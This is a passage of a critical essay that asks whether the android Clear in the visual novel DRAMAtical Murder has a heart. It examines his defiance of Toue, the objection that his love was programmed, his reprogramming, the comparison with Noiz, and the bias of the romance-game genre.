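Clear's questions about death suggest that he has something to lose. As Sexton notes, robot fiction often treats the inability to feel pain, or to die for good, as grounds for denying a machine personhood. (The dissertation concentrates on four works, including Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and the game *Detroit: Become Human*, but not *DRAMAtical Murder*.) Clear is hard to judge by this standard because he dies, comes back after repairs and may later break down permanently. But being able to die can't be what gives someone a heart, since a washing machine can also break beyond repair and loses nothing when it does.

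Understanding death is more relevant, but Clear could have learned the facts about death from a book. It matters more that he has wishes that death will cut short, such as his wish to hug Aoba back. But wanting to live isn't a reliable sign of a heart, because some of the human characters hardly want to. In *re:code*, Mink, whom nobody takes for a machine, tells Aoba that he has been much like a dead man since he lost his whole tribe, and Aoba has to insist that he is alive.

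Clear's sacrifice is more convincing. His defiance of Toue seems to reveal a will, since a machine that only ever did what its maker wanted would show no sign of one. The Alphas call Clear defective, and faulty machines also fail to do what their makers want, but his behaviour is too coherent to look much like a fault. He knows whom he is protecting, can explain why, and carries on when his body starts to fail.

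But a machine that breaks one command may be following another. If Clear had a stronger command to protect Aoba, either from his grandfather or from Aoba's voice, he could defy Toue without having any will of his own.

### What Aoba's opinion is worth

Aoba tells the dying Clear that Clear is the most human person he has ever known. Aoba is a better witness than most because he has been inside Clear's mind. His power, Scrap, works on minds, so if it works on Clear, then by the rules of the story Clear presumably has one. But that mind might still lack feelings, and Aoba is hardly impartial, since he loves Clear and is trying to comfort him as he dies. Aoba also seems to use "human" to mean something like "kind", though humans can be unkind, as Toue is.

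Edwards (2025), in *Digital Monsters*, describes a relevant disagreement among scholars, although the article is about legal personhood in the anime series *Digimon Adventure*, not this game. Gibert and Martin suggest that an artificial intelligence would need sentience or autonomy to have the value of a natural person. Coeckelbergh thinks that relationships of value arise from outward signs rather than inner ones. On Coeckelbergh's view, Aoba would be right to treat Clear as someone who matters even if he could never find out what Clear felt. That is a good reason not to control Clear with Scrap, but it is not a reason to think he has a heart, because a heart is a capacity of Clear's own, which Aoba can't create just by treating him well.

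Edwards explains that in Shinto, spirits called *kami* inhabit all things, and that the scholar Anne Allison uses the term "techno-animism" for a related outlook in Japanese popular media. A player who shares that outlook may need little persuading that an android has a spirit. But if everything has a spirit, so do the Alphas and Clear's umbrella. The *kokoro* that matters in Clear's route has to be something more specific, because Clear cares about Aoba and the Alphas don't.

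### Could someone have installed his love?

Clear's history gives a sceptic a single explanation for all this evidence. His grandfather reprogrammed him, and his devotion to Aoba began when he heard Aoba's voice. That voice can instil Aoba's will in other people, and TV Tropes mentions an even greater power that emerges when Aoba's life may be in danger, as it may have been when Clear first heard him. If the new program and the voice made Clear devoted, he would say that he loved Aoba and dreaded leaving him, and he would die for him, whether or not he felt anything.

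This is the most serious objection to Clear's heart, but it mixes the claim that his love isn't real with the claim that it isn't his own. A programmer might install a love that Clear truly feels. People also fall in love for reasons they didn't choose, sometimes including the sound of a voice, and their love is still real. The objection therefore doesn't show that Clear feels nothing, but it does make his devoted behaviour weaker evidence of feeling, because programming alone could explain it.

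It is harder to say whether Clear's love is his own. Upbringing shapes people too, and nobody chooses who brings them up. But a parent can only influence a child, who may turn out quite differently from what the parent intended, whereas a programmer may be able to set a trait directly. Until his death, Clear's grandfather not only programmed Clear but also raised him as a son, which suggests that the programming left part of Clear's character to be shaped by his upbringing.

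The Alphas seem to give this reply only limited support. They share Clear's design, and TV Tropes lists them as perfect examples of the white-haired villain with a black heart, which Clear was also supposed to be. The design alone therefore can't explain why he is kind. But his grandfather reprogrammed him and not the Alphas, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Clear's childhood from the effect of his program. That would require an android with the same program who wasn't raised by a grandfather, and the story doesn't include one.

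Noiz is a more useful case, because he was Aoba's opponent in the match where Clear first heard the voice, and it didn't turn him into a servant. *The search for human connection*, a 2025 fan essay that quotes the game at length, includes Noiz's own account of how, after losing, he wanted to fight Aoba again and win. So the voice doesn't produce devotion in everyone who hears it, but it might in a machine that Toue built to obey him, if Aoba sounds enough like Toue.

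The best evidence that Clear's love is his own comes at the end, when he wants something that may be bad for Aoba. A reader commenting on Blerdy Otome's review calls the couple's last intimate moment a dilemma, because it will traumatise Aoba. Programming meant to look after Aoba would be unlikely to make Clear ask for it. Clear seems aware of the problem, since in the *re:code* version he asks twice whether Aoba is really all right with it. He has a wish of his own and worries that it will hurt Aoba, so his devotion has become more than service, however it started.

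### Rewriting a heart

In the bad ending, Toue reprograms Clear and his kindness disappears. People on Midorijima routinely edit other people just as easily, so the change doesn't prove that Clear's kindness was only ever a setting.

Mizuki, a human whom Morphine brainwashed, thought of his gang as his family. According to the DRAMAtical Murder Wiki, he admits that he has watched the gang drift apart and is afraid of ending up alone, before Aoba's failed rescue breaks his mind. According to TV Tropes, a man named Ryuuhou forced tattoos on Koujaku as part of his training to lead a yakuza family, and the tattoos fed his anger until he killed everyone in the family's compound, including his mother.

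Some of this rewriting needs no special power. In the *re:code* ending centred on Virus and Trip, the two men rely on captivity and time. They keep Aoba prisoner, and Virus tells him that humans adapt well to changes in their surroundings and that he only has to get used to them, "both in heart and on body".

Morphine turned Mizuki against his friends, and nobody would conclude from this that he had never cared about his gang. Likewise, Toue's success with Clear shows that Clear's kindness was vulnerable, but leaves open whether it was real.

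Machines may still be easier to rewrite than people. Toue repairs Clear and gives him a new character, whereas Aoba ruins Mizuki by trying to repair him. Aoba also resists Virus and Trip for some time, refusing food and biting Virus's hand. But Clear's attachment to Aoba survives the reprogramming, even if it takes a horrible form. Ease of rewriting is also a poor test of whether someone has a heart. If Toue perfected a way to change human minds in a second, the people he used it on would still have had hearts up to that moment.

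### Noiz and the test of pain

Noiz is a counterexample to the idea that someone who can't feel pain can't have a heart. A sceptic might use that idea against fictional robots, which, as Sexton observes, are usually immune to pain. According to *The search for human connection*, Noiz feels pain only in his tongue. As a child he couldn't understand other children and upset one of them, and his parents eventually locked him in his room and told him to stay away from people.

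The essay opens by claiming that a person who can't feel pain can't connect with others. In the game, Aoba similarly tells Noiz that people learn to deal with each other better by hurting and being hurt. Aoba may be right that pain teaches consideration, and Noiz certainly missed some of those lessons. But Noiz also remembers being so lonely at first that he cried himself to sleep. He says he had never known pain before he took damage in Rhyme, so he was suffering from loneliness before he knew what physical pain felt like. The essay later puts much of the blame on the isolation his parents imposed.

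*Re:code* adds a quieter scene in a hospital bed, in which Noiz holds Aoba and notices that he is warm. Aoba reflects that it is normal for humans to feel pain, have body warmth and have emotions. This is new to Noiz, who is properly feeling another person's warmth for the first time. Clear, the android, felt it when his grandfather hugged him, years before he met Aoba. If feeling warmth were the test for having a heart, Clear would have passed it before Noiz, who is human.

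Noiz also undermines a common reason for trusting other people's reports of pain. Sexton draws on Elaine Scarry's *The Body in Pain*, which contrasts the certainty of the person in pain with the doubt of the person who hears about it. People tend to get over that doubt when the other person's body is like their own. Noiz's body looks like anyone else's but hardly feels pain, so appearance is an unreliable guide to what a body feels. The machinery in Clear's hand is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the ache in his chest.

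Noiz had applied the same test to himself and failed it. He says Rhyme made him feel less like a monster or a "reject", which is much the same insult the Alphas use for Clear.

### A game that rewards affection

Clear is a love interest in a romance game, which gives the story a reason to grant him a heart. Bruno's *Artificial Intimacy* examines an earlier game, *Kikaijikake no Ibu*, in which the player courts two female androids. As the relationship becomes more intimate, the androids become more capable of emotion, until they can return the player's love. Bruno points out that they become human in a way that suits the player, and reads this as an ironic admission that the relationship is make-believe.

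*To (Sub)Serve Man* (Bruno, 2023), a later article about a romance game for women, describes the "intimate scripts" that such games follow. These are shared expectations about how two characters will grow closer, and they depend partly on how the characters address each other. The plot, the setting and the characters' looks encourage the player to feel affection and empathy. Neither article is about *DRAMAtical Murder*, but Clear goes from calling Aoba "Master" to using his name, and then declares his love, which would suit such a script very well.

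So the game is biased towards giving Clear a heart. A love interest who turned out to feel nothing would spoil the good ending, and Aoba doesn't discover in any ending that Clear's love was empty. The way Clear dies also makes it hard to stay sceptical, because he falls to pieces in Aoba's arms. Sexton argues that robot fiction often creates empathy for artificial humans by destroying their bodies. The television series can also win viewers over. Ekens exclaimed that Aoba had even taught Clear to love, then joked that she must have Stockholm syndrome.

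A biased author can still give good reasons, and parts of Clear's route don't flatter the player. The good ending requires the player to give up control of him, and the love scene that should be the reward takes place while he is dying. In *re:code*, his first happiness has nothing to do with Aoba, so the player can't take credit for it. The television version, in which loving Aoba gives Clear his heart, is closer to the pattern Bruno found, even though it has no player to reward.

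The bias is a bigger problem with the Alphas. The player hears about Clear's childhood, listens to him sing and watches him make a fool of himself, but meets the Alphas mainly as enemies. The evidence that they have no hearts is therefore much weaker than the evidence that he has one. If the writers had given one of them a route, he would probably have turned out to have a heart too.
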